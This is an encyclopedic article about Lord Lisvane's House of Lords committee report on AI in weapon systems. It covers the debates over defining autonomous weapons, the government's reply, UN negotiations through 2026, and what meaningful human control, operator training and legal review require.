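# Lord Lisvane and the House of Lords report on AI in weapon systems

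## Lord Lisvane and the committee he chaired

Robert Rogers, Lord Lisvane (born 1950), is a British peer and a former Clerk of the House of Commons, the most senior official of the elected chamber. In 2023 he chaired a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapon systems. Its report, *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, came out on 1 December 2023. It is about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), weapons that do some or all of the finding, choosing and attacking of a target without a person directing each step.

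The committee accepted that British forces should use AI but criticised the Ministry of Defence, which had promised to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in adopting it. In *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the UK Parliament summary that accompanied the report, the members wrote that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", meaning that practice had fallen short of aspiration. The ministry had written principles but too little to show how it would apply them.

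### From Commons clerk to crossbench peer

Rogers comes from Cardiff and read Anglo-Saxon, Norse and Celtic at Oxford. According to Government Exchange's *The Lord Lisvane KCB DL*, he briefly researched Anglo-Saxon colour words and worked at the Ministry of Defence, also briefly, before becoming an assistant clerk in the House of Commons in 1972. Clerks are politically neutral officials who advise members on procedure and run the staff of select committees. These committees are small cross-party groups that question ministers and outside experts and publish reports. Rogers did both kinds of work as he rose through the ranks. Middle Temple's *Masters of the Bench* lists him as Clerk of Legislation from 2006 to 2009, Clerk Assistant from 2009 to 2011, and Clerk of the House and chief executive of its staff from 2011 to 2014.

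Lisvane's post most relevant to weapons came much earlier, when he was clerk of the Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s. He declared this as an interest on 7 September 2023, when defence officials and their minister appeared before his Lords committee. The Commons committee had recently attacked the way the ministry buys equipment, and Lisvane remarked that its criticisms had "an extraordinarily familiar ring to them". The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day records the exchange. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister who sat on the Lords committee, later told the House that this experience gave the chairman an advantage over many of the other members.

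David Cameron, then prime minister, nominated Rogers for a life peerage, which he received in December 2014. He took his title from a northern suburb of Cardiff and, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Lisvane*, entered the Lords on 22 January 2015. He sits as a crossbencher, meaning he belongs to no party group. He co-wrote *How Parliament Works*, a standard textbook now in its eighth edition, and has written two collections of parliamentary lore. In a profile for *Civil Service World*, Hennessy (2015) called him "a kind of social anthropologist" of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Lord Lisvane* still listed him as a member in July 2026, and he voted on the Crime and Policing Bill on 25 March that year. It is unclear whether he has spoken on AI in the House since April 2024.

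### What a special inquiry committee can do

Many Lords select committees are permanent and follow a broad field such as the economy. A special inquiry committee takes a single question, has about a year to answer it, and ceases to exist once it has reported. Since 2012 the House has usually appointed four committees of this temporary kind each session, as the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) explains. (The Liaison Committee is the body that shares out committee resources among competing topics.)

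Such a committee invites written submissions, questions witnesses in public and makes recommendations. The government must reply, normally within two months, but it does not have to follow the recommendations. The committee cannot change the law, redirect spending or make a department do anything, and it no longer exists after the inquiry to follow up with the government. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of Lisvane's committee, pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date, and complained in 2024 that ministers had ignored the request.

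An earlier inquiry gives some idea of how much influence Lords committees have on government policy. In 2018 a Lords special inquiry committee on AI asked the government to align its definition of autonomous weapons with those of other countries. The government declined. After the Liaison Committee repeated the recommendation, the government adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems. It still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon when the Lords chose their topics for 2023.

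### How the inquiry came about

Peers sent in 20 proposals for inquiries by September 2022. One came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the 2018 committee on AI and now wanted an inquiry into AI in weapons alone. The House of Lords Liaison Committee judged the proposals by whether they would draw on members' knowledge, complement the work of Commons committees, cross departmental boundaries and fit into a year. It heard the shortlisted proposers in person on 28 November and picked four subjects: AI in weapon systems, primary and community health care, schooling for 11- to 16-year-olds, and horticulture.

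The House agreed to the list on 15 December 2022 and showed little interest in weapons. According to Hansard (2022), the official record of debates, five peers responded to the motion. They asked whether the committees would look beyond England and why no committee would review how past Acts had worked. The House appointed the weapons committee on 31 January 2023, and the committee published its call for evidence on 6 March, as the Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023) noted.

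The committee had to finish by the end of November. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a Conservative member, said in the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 that it had confined itself to lethal weapons because time was short. In the same debate (Hansard, 2024), Lord Houghton of Richmond, a crossbench member, regretted that the subject left out the "grey zone" of hostile acts short of open war, where states can use AI to spread falsehoods and undermine democracy. He thought this form of conflict was less regulated than the battlefield and a greater threat to the country's way of life.

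### Members, witnesses and visits

Thirteen members attended the session with James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, in September 2023. Lord Browne of Ladyton had been Labour's Defence Secretary, and Lord Hamilton a Conservative defence minister. Lord Houghton was a former Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces. The Bishop of Coventry and Lord Mitchell, who described himself as "an IT person", were also members. Two specialist advisers supplied technical knowledge: Professor Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow, and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Cathy Adams, a staff lawyer, advised the members on the law of war.

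Several members declared outside interests in the subject at the first public session, on 23 March 2023. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that session lists six defence and security businesses that Houghton chaired or advised, all of which use AI in their products. Lord Fairfax of Cameron co-owned a private security company. Browne was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a director of two other bodies that work on arms control. Lisvane declared only that a son-in-law had done consultancy work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war.

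The committee took evidence on law before technology. Its first three witnesses were all legal specialists, and Lisvane opened by asking them how to define AWS and why it mattered, which he called a "$64,000 question". By the end of the thirteenth session, with Cartlidge, the committee had asked 190 numbered questions. Members also travelled to Cambridge and Scotland, and visited the Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, from which Britain runs its military operations overseas. Clement-Jones said they had "learned a huge amount" there.

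Some committee members were unhappy with the evidence they heard. Houghton told the House in 2024 that the gloom about autonomous weapons had come from the expert witnesses, not the members. He said the technical evidence varied so widely on risk and timescale that he never quite lost the sense that he had missed "some killer fact". Hamilton did not understand why the committee had seen so many people from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He had feared a report hostile to new technology and was relieved by the one he got. Both men had spent years in the defence establishment and saw the witnesses from an insider's perspective. Houghton also said that members across the committee changed their minds as they came to see that armed forces such as Britain's already work under strict rules on lethal force.

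The committee's members agreed on the text of the report, but they were not all equally convinced by every part of it. Hamilton, who had signed it, told the House that he did not expect international humanitarian law to provide an answer, because he saw no prospect of states agreeing to tighten that law.

### Autonomy, the law of war and the 2022 policy

The Ministry of Defence defines AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do work normally needing human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn the task from data. Autonomy is a different property. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the committee that one could call a land mine autonomous, though it has no intelligence. He added that autonomy usually belongs to one function of a weapon, such as identifying objects, rather than to the whole weapon.

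For this reason the ministry treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 sets out five levels, which the committee reproduced:

1. **Human operated.** A person does the work.
2. **Operator assistance.** The system helps the operator.
3. **Task autonomy.** The operator starts a pre-set task and the system carries it out independently.
4. **Conditional autonomy.** The operator selects an action, and the system performs it under supervision and in specified conditions.
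5. **Highly autonomous.** The system makes its own decisions within goals that people have set.

A single weapon can move along this scale. In the 2024 debate, Hamilton gave the example of Phalanx, the gun that protects many Royal Navy ships against incoming missiles. A crew can fire it manually or switch it to an automatic mode, in which it identifies targets and fires by itself. The scale also does not show where a weapon becomes unacceptable. The committee adopted the idea of a spectrum and asked the government to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons separately.

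Limits on what a weapon may do come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols and long-standing custom, and it binds every side in a war, whoever started it. Four principles run through it:

- **Distinction** requires forces to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian property.
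- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- **Necessity** allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires.
- **Humanity** rules out suffering beyond that purpose.

Applying these principles takes judgement, which is difficult for machines. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, gave the committee an example concerning distinction. An incoming projectile is always a military target, whereas a hospital is a civilian object that an army may temporarily use as a base. A machine that works from a fixed description of its target can therefore classify the projectile more easily than the hospital.

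Lubell's example concerned proportionality. A precise weapon does less damage around its target, so an attack that would once have killed too many civilians to be lawful may now be permitted. Commanders can then carry out strikes that they would previously have called off, so the total harm may not fall even though each strike does less.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to which Britain is a party, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this Article 36 review itself, and no international body has to approve the result. Software complicates the review because an update can change a weapon's behaviour after the review is complete.

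The ministry has its own rules in addition to the law. With the 2022 strategy it issued a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which contains five ethical principles for military AI. The ministry undertook to consider the effects of AI on people, keep human responsibility clear, ensure that the people involved understand the systems, reduce bias and unintended harm, and show that the systems are reliable. The statement also set up an ethics advisory panel. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and repeats that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

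The British branch of Stop Killer Robots objected that the statement did not explain how anyone would decide what involvement was appropriate. The House of Lords Liaison Committee recorded that criticism in its case for an inquiry. A year later, the committee that conducted the inquiry made much the same criticism of the policy as a whole.

### The report, the reply and the debate

The committee's main requests were that the government press for an international agreement on autonomous weapons, adopt a definition of them, seek a ban on AI in the command of nuclear forces, and keep weapons under human control from design to use. The government had two months to reply, until the start of February 2024. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its response almost three weeks late, on 21 February, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024). The response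 covers all 36 of the report's conclusions and recommendations.

The Lords debated both documents on Friday 19 April 2024, on a motion to "take note" of the report, which lets peers discuss a subject without deciding anything. Lisvane moved the motion and gave the reply a mixed reception. He also softened the committee's main charge by adding the word "entirely", telling the House that aspiration had "not entirely lived up to reality".

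## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and whether a new treaty is needed

Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. The Lords committee thought this made it harder for ministers to form policy and take a full part in international talks, so it offered two definitions. The government rejected both, along with the committee's call for an international agreement. It feared that a definition would lead to a ban, and that a ban would hold back Britain more than its enemies.

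### The committee's two definitions

*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) reproduces the definitions that the committee wanted ministers to adopt "without further delay". The committee defined fully autonomous weapons as "systems that, once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" and can do so "without further intervention by an operator". It defined partially autonomous weapons as those with "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target.

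The words "once activated" mean that somebody has already switched the weapon on or launched it. This is true of every fully autonomous weapon, so human activation cannot make a weapon less than fully autonomous. The definition also sets no limit on the time between activation and attack, which could be a second or a year.

To "identify, select, and engage", a weapon must be able to do all three tasks: recognise what an object is, pick it as a target and attack it. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a pilot does not select its target, so it falls outside the definition. The word "can" in the definition means that a weapon with all three abilities qualifies even if its crew always operates it by hand.

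The phrase "with lethal force" excludes jammers and unarmed surveillance drones. It is the least clear part of the definition, because it could mean force aimed at people or any force strong enough to kill them. In September 2023, Lord Fairfax of Cameron gave the minister the example of a person who releases a swarm of defensive drones against an attacking swarm, after which the defending drones select how to fight without human direction. Neither swarm has anyone on board. If destroying machines does not count as lethal force, the defending swarm is not fully autonomous under the definition, even if it operates independently.

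The last part, "without further intervention by an operator", concerns only the person using the weapon. The engineers who programmed it and the commanders who wrote its rules of engagement are not operators in the ordinary sense. A weapon still qualifies if a supervisor can stop the attack, as long as it can complete the attack without help. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, read the committee the American definition, which expressly includes weapons that a human can override. That definition is also wider than the committee's, because it requires a weapon only to "select and engage targets" and does not mention lethal force.

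Neither of the committee's definitions mentions AI or any other technology. Lisvane explained in an interview with Salerno-Garthwaite (2023), in *Lords*, that the committee had avoided technical detail and "simply said" that a system showing certain behaviours was fully or partially autonomous. He thought the result was robust, "at least against foreseeable change", but accepted that something "wholly unforeseen" might appear, in which case states would need to have already agreed how to amend the definition.

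This answers one of the ministry's earlier objections, that a narrow definition would soon go out of date. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness agreed with the government that definitions tied to technology would quickly become redundant, and so preferred to define the weapons by function, as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Another witness, Paddy Walker, told the committee that he had some sympathy with the view that people should not get "too hung up on precise definitions".

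The ministry once had a definition, which the Lords committee on AI criticised in 2018. It covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so Britain could have bought weapons that chose their own targets and still said it had no autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapon reviews, objected that this definition put autonomous weapons "in the realm of science fiction". Its paper *Lords AI committee* also quotes the peers' warning of "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry".

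The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology at the time that most states at the UN used a less demanding definition. They counted a weapon as autonomous if it operated without further human intervention after launch, or if it selected its own targets. The 2023 committee's definition of "fully" autonomous is close to this.

The government later adopted NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that does not cover weapons as such. Lord Browne complained in the 2024 debate that it also leaves words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined. Cartlidge did not seem to know of the definition when Lord Clement-Jones raised it in September 2023. Cartlidge said "Pass" and doubted that it existed, but by the end of the session he had a copy and offered to send it to the committee.

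### Phalanx, the anti-tank mine and Brimstone

Cartlidge used the Phalanx gun to explain the ministry's position. According to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's transcript of 7 September 2023, he said that the gun works only if someone switches it on after the commanding officer judges that a threat justifies it. He said Phalanx would be fully autonomous if it could "just choose to come on and engage". Fairfax suggested that it was fully autonomous "once it is turned on". Cartlidge replied that the human involvement meant it had only "elements of autonomy". Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, added that people had programmed the situations in which the gun would fire. He said there would be no human accountability with a fully autonomous weapon.

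Under the committee's wording, however, Phalanx in automatic mode is fully autonomous, unless "lethal force" means force against people. Switching on the gun counts as activation, and Phalanx then identifies incoming missiles, selects them and fires without the operator doing anything more. Lord Hamilton described Phalanx in its automatic mode as "a completely automated weapons system" and said he would be surprised if the navy were not using it as an AWS against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

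Under Cartlidge's test, almost no weapon is fully autonomous, because it would have to start itself to qualify. Lincoln's test is even stricter, since under it a weapon is fully autonomous only if nobody is accountable for it. A government that always holds someone accountable could therefore never own a fully autonomous weapon, regardless of what its weapons do.

Calling Phalanx fully autonomous does not mean that Britain should give it up. Hamilton recalled that when the committee asked witnesses from Stop Killer Robots about the gun, they said their objections did not apply to it. If so, even campaigners for a treaty do not want to ban every weapon that such a definition would cover.

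Cartlidge, the minister, also used the anti-tank mine as an example. Once soldiers have laid it, a passing vehicle sets it off with no human involvement. He wondered whether to call this autonomous or automatic, and thought the difference might be "semantic". The witness who defined weapons by function counted a mine as "a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system". But a simple mine may fall outside both of the committee's definitions, because a fuse that reacts to a vehicle's weight hardly identifies or selects a target, and it does not make decisions, which even the "partially" autonomous category seems to require.

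Cartlidge said that Brimstone, a British missile for use against armoured vehicles, also had elements of autonomy. Depending on the version and mode, it can follow a laser that a person points at the target or search for a vehicle with its own radar. The missile is at most partially autonomous when it follows the laser, because a person selects the target, but it could meet every part of the definition of a fully autonomous weapon when it uses its radar. Because the committee defined such weapons by what they "can" do, a missile that has the radar mode may count as fully autonomous even when a crew uses only the laser.

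The definition of "partially" autonomous weapons is too broad, whereas Cartlidge's test is too narrow. "Varying degrees" sets no minimum, the list of critical functions is open-ended, and identifying an object counts as much as attacking it. A gun whose sight can distinguish a tank from a lorry might qualify even if a soldier aims it and pulls the trigger. Lord Grocott, a member of the committee, asked Cartlidge whether the ministry thought that all such weapons simply had degrees of autonomy. If nearly every modern weapon is partially autonomous, the term does little to help decide which ones need special rules. The definition would do little harm in an internal policy document, but it would need a threshold in a treaty.

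### Why the government refused

The UK Government replied that it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt "an official or operative definition of AWS at this time". It cited the adequacy of existing law, the risk of a ban, the conduct of adversaries and the committee's emphasis on what a weapon could do.

The government argued that international humanitarian law already prohibits the behaviour that worried the committee. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who answered the April 2024 debate, said that defining the weapons would "not strengthen their lawful use". Lisvane thought a definition would still help Britain make policy and give it more influence in negotiations. Browne asked how ministers could engage with the regulation of autonomous weapons if they could not find "even provisional words" for them.

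Cartlidge told the committee that fully autonomous weapons would probably be unlawful "by their very nature", because they lack appropriate human involvement. This unintentionally strengthened Browne's case, because if the law rules out a whole class of weapons, the people who buy and use weapons need to know which ones belong to it.

The government's main fear was that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the "starting point" for a treaty banning certain systems. It accepted that the committee did not intend this, but said that such a treaty would threaten British defence at "the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. The fear is less convincing because the United States has an official definition that has not committed it to a ban, and it opposed binding rules in 2026. Britain referred to the American definition in a joint submission to the UN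 in 2023. Lincoln had also sounded more relaxed than the government did in its eventual reply, telling the committee that a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing", provided that it was not too constraining.

The government also expected adversaries to use legal instruments to restrain Britain while ignoring the rules themselves. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, gave the example of the ban on cluster munitions, which Britain has joined but some major military powers have not. This is the government's best argument against a treaty, but it is a weaker argument against a definition, because wording in a British policy paper gives adversaries no new legal means of restraining the country.

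Clement-Jones asked Minto to explain how new international law would threaten defence interests. Minto said he had no time to answer all his questions on the law and would write to him. Browne thought vagueness could help Britain's adversaries. He cited evidence from Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, who had warned that unscrupulous states can develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

The government's remaining objection was to the word "can". It argued that because the committee's definition is based on what a weapon might do, regardless of the controls on it, a ban could cover "even systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice". This is a fair reading of the text, since the definition would cover Phalanx even in manual mode. Lisvane's explanation was narrower, since he spoke of behaviour that a system "exhibits". The government could have proposed wording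 that covered a weapon only in its autonomous mode, but it rejected the definition outright. The American definition, which Cartlidge called helpful, also uses "can".

Without a definition, outsiders cannot check the government's assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Clement-Jones told the House that the lack of a definition "allows for the assertion". Minto repeated the assurance later in the same debate. Phalanx is consistent with the assurance under Cartlidge's test but contradicts it on a straightforward reading of the committee's test.

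The ministry had support in the House from Earl Attlee, a Conservative who was not on the committee. He agreed with the report in general but was "relaxed" about the lack of a definition. He thought a definition might exclude developments nobody had anticipated, a problem Lisvane hoped to solve by agreeing how to amend the definition. Lord Holmes of Richmond, another Conservative, disagreed with Attlee and compared making policy without a definition to nailing gelignite to a wall.

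Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, said that the lack of an agreed definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder. She suggested an agreed framework instead. Labour came to power three months later, but it is unclear whether the party has moved closer to a definition.

### An "effective international instrument"

The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts towards "a swift agreement of an effective international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons". According to UK Parliament's summary, this could be a binding treaty or a non-binding document clarifying how international humanitarian law applies. In either case, the committee said states should agree what a weapon must do to comply with the law, and prohibit weapons that do not comply. People would have to keep their moral agency.

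Leaving the form open probably made the recommendation easier for the whole committee to support. But it also avoided the hardest question, whether the document should be binding, and a non-binding document cannot prohibit anything. States already have one such text, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, recommended it to the House as an alternative to new law. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by April 2024, including Britain, France and the United States, but not Russia or China.

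Lisvane told the House that reports of Israel using AI to identify targets in Gaza were "clear evidence of the urgency" of an agreement. Minto answered that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". He wanted Britain to develop standards with its allies and to expose dangerous uses of military AI by others. He also said Britain would stay active in the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

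Hamilton, a signatory, saw no prospect of states tightening IHL. Hansard records him as "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front". Attlee thought a treaty would be hard to negotiate even if governments gave it a very high priority. His doubts came from the war in Ukraine, where each side jams the radio links to the other's drones. A drone that can find and attack a target by itself does not need the link, so an army fighting for survival will use one if it can.

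### The UN talks since 2023

The Convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. In September 2023, Browne had told Cartlidge that more than 90 countries favoured a binding instrument, but that Russia was using the consensus rule as a veto. Cartlidge defended the Convention as an effective forum, and pointed to a joint statement on autonomous weapons by Britain and 70 other countries in October 2022.

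The UN General Assembly votes by majority and has moved faster, though its resolutions do not bind states. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in November 2023, affirmed that international law applies to them. Britain supported it, as Clement-Jones noted with approval. The Assembly passed further resolutions in 2024 and 2025.

Also in 2023, the Convention's members told the Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Like the Lords committee, they left open whether it should be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes the draft's progress. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later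 more than 70 states agreed. It is unclear whether Britain was one of them.

On 4 September 2026, as the experts' last session was closing, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report, but a heavily diluted one, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. (Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.)

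The decision then passed to the Convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules. Britain did not sponsor the proposal. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

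Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key terms were in square brackets, meaning states had not agreed on them. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

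States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle its content or legal status. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that António Guterres, the secretary-general, had hoped for a binding deal that year. Campaigners called the agreement a two-year delay and blamed Russia and the United States. Neither ABC News nor Løvold records what position Britain took.

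Hamilton's prediction has held up well so far, at least for binding rules. Minto's "gift to our adversaries" is harder to reconcile with what happened in Geneva. Delegates from Russia, the adversary the government named in its reply, worked until the early hours to prevent even a promise to negotiate. If Russia had expected a treaty to restrict only its rivals, it would have had reason to welcome one. It may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of refusing to sign, but it evidently saw some disadvantage in new rules.

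Any instrument that states draw up by 2028 will again need the consent of Russia and the United States. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the Convention. Britain would have to change its policy to join them, since Minto told the Lords in 2024 that the Convention's expert group was "the most appropriate international forum".

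## What human control requires, from the battlefield to nuclear weapons

According to Hansard, the Earl of Minto told the Lords in April 2024, after rejecting both a definition and a treaty, that "the key safeguard over military AI" was human involvement throughout a weapon's life. The committee also wanted people involved throughout, but it asked for them to have control, above all when a weapon selects and attacks a target. A person can be involved at some stage of a weapon's life without controlling what it does.

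### Why accountability depends on control

The committee reasoned that a person must answer for each attack, because nobody can put a machine on trial, and that people can fairly be held to account only for things they could control. It therefore asked the government to build "meaningful human control" into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys, so that accountability "can clearly be assigned". Control had to begin with the design and continue through deployment.

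Few people dispute that machines cannot be accountable. States agreed on this at the UN weapons talks in 2019, and the UK Government replied that it "entirely" agreed with the committee. The ministry believes it can already assign responsibility through safety "duty holders", rules of engagement and the chain of command. These arrangements always make someone responsible, even if that person could not have foreseen the attack.

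Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, an American military AI programme, spoke to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June 2023 about draft articles on autonomous weapons that Britain had co-sponsored that year. Under the articles, commanders are expected to judge beforehand whether an attack will do excessive harm to civilians. Nolan argued that this is "an impossible task" if the weapon picks the exact time, place and target.

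It is less clear that the law itself requires human control. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require it. He thought control essential for now because machines make mistakes, but he could conceive of a weapon that always identified the right target and hit it lawfully. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, argued that the law and ethics of war exist to make people responsible for the use of force, however good a machine's results are. The committee's insistence on "human moral agency" is closer to Enemark's view. As AI improves and makes fewer mistakes, Deverell's reason for control will weaken, but Enemark's will still apply.

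Tsvetelina Van Benthem, then an international law researcher at Oxford who gave evidence with Deverell, pointed out that a state can break the law without any individual committing a crime. Britain could therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon even if no commander was guilty of a crime.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

The government replied that it ensures meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". It said the context includes the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risk that the system will not behave as intended. A battle at sea may justify more autonomy than one in a city. Human involvement means that qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" the system at many points in its life. They test it and train its users before use, set its limits and monitor it during use,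 and investigate and update it afterwards.

This is a sensible account of how armed forces govern any complicated weapon, but it does not guarantee control over a particular attack. Suppose engineers test a drone thoroughly, lawyers approve it, and a trained officer sets its limits and launches it. The drone then chooses its own targets, and nobody can recall it. Many people have influenced and limited the drone, yet none decided to attack the vehicle it destroys. Minto nevertheless told the Lords that Britain would always have context-appropriate involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control".

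Lord Fairfax had tested this point by asking ministers whether a human order to release a defensive drone swarm was enough involvement, even if the drones made every later decision themselves. In the transcript published by the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, James Cartlidge answered that this was "arguably" lawful if the drones had tight limits and were not fully autonomous. Fairfax said that the drones in his example were fully autonomous. Paul Lincoln referred him back to the limits set during design, and neither he nor Cartlidge gave a plain yes or no.

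Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher who also worked with Stop Killer Robots, shared the campaign's objection to the ministry's phrase and added that it leaves open how anyone would measure or check the involvement. She preferred "meaningful human control", but that is vague too. Van Benthem said it could mean anything from programming a weapon and training its users to approving every use of force. The committee accepted that the right amount of control varies with the weapon, the mission and the place, which is close to the ministry's view. But it wanted the ministry to work out a minimum, and the government's reply does not contain one.

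Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, offered a possible compromise to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in May 2023. Under what he called "prior control", the operator thinks through what might happen and tells the machine in advance what to do in each case. The machine then acts alone, carrying out choices a person has already made. Lord Browne doubted that this would work, because witnesses had told the committee that an algorithm can behave differently in what look like identical circumstances. Prior control also depends on the operator foreseeing every moral choice that might come up.

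### Operators who can overrule a machine

The committee wanted the ministry to train operators well enough that they would have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions". The government agreed, adding only that an operator does not need an engineer's technical knowledge. It was exploring a new military trade, the "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification. Lisvane welcomed this in the debate.

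Training may not be enough, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Nolan admitted that a week before the hearing she had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a change ChatGPT suggested. She thought that eliminating the bias was "probably a pipe dream". She also said that people are very bad at supervising a reliable machine, which is among the most boring jobs anyone can give them. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, said that drone pilots get tired and rely on the machine while the risk is low, and are unprepared when the situation suddenly becomes dangerous.

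Nolan repeated a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During a training exercise, a navy pilot selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected that something was blocking the firing tube, switched to another tube and launched a live missile. The system worked as designed, but it could not distinguish training from combat. Teaching the pilot how to override it would have been little help, because the pilot did not know it was about to intervene.

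Machines can also correct human weaknesses. Lincoln said that a soldier who is cold, wet, tired and hungry is more likely to make mistakes, and that better analysis would help. Van Diggelen wanted machines to warn users when an output is uncertain or a situation is new to the system, so that people learn when to trust it. This seems more promising than simply telling operators to be sceptical.

### Testing, learning and the "black box"

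The committee asked for standards for testing autonomous weapons, but accepted that testing them in every situation they could meet may be impossible. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, said, for example, that software trained mainly on pictures of tanks against dark-green European countryside may miss a tank in the desert. The ministry can fill the gap with artificial images, but Copinger-Symes accepted, when Browne pressed him, that it could never eliminate bias. The government promised to review its testing standards and to test systems again after retraining. Lisvane told the House that the government had provided no detail on how it would create the new standards.

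Weapons that learn in use also pose a problem for legal review. Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo told Lisvane, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that AI is "a form of agency" that learns by interacting with its surroundings, rather than just another digital tool. Yusef argued that after enough updates, the weapon in the field is no longer the one lawyers examined in its Article 36 review.

The committee therefore wanted the ministry to set thresholds for a new review. Lincoln said that a machine that had taught itself to do "something substantially different" would need another review. Copinger-Symes said the ministry was looking at ways to assess a weapon in the field but was "probably not there yet". The Bishop of Coventry asked how long a review takes, but the witnesses had no figures. In 2024 the government confirmed that a new review "would be appropriate" if an update materially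 changed a weapon, but it did not explain what counts as material. A weapon that learns continuously may also change without anyone issuing an update. Switching off learning during missions and reviewing each new version before release would be safer, though the weapon would adapt more slowly.

Browne asked Lincoln whether a "black box", a system that even its builders do not understand, could pass an Article 36 review. Lincoln replied that people need to understand how a weapon operates and the "safe and repeatable steps" it takes, and that the weapon must be demonstrably reliable. Understanding and reliability are different tests, because a neural network can perform well in thousands of trials without anyone being able to explain a particular result. A black box can therefore pass if the ministry requires only reliability, but requiring explanations would rule out much of modern AI. Lord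 Houghton suggested a firmer rule of never putting into service a weapon whose output is beyond human comprehension or impossible to forecast.

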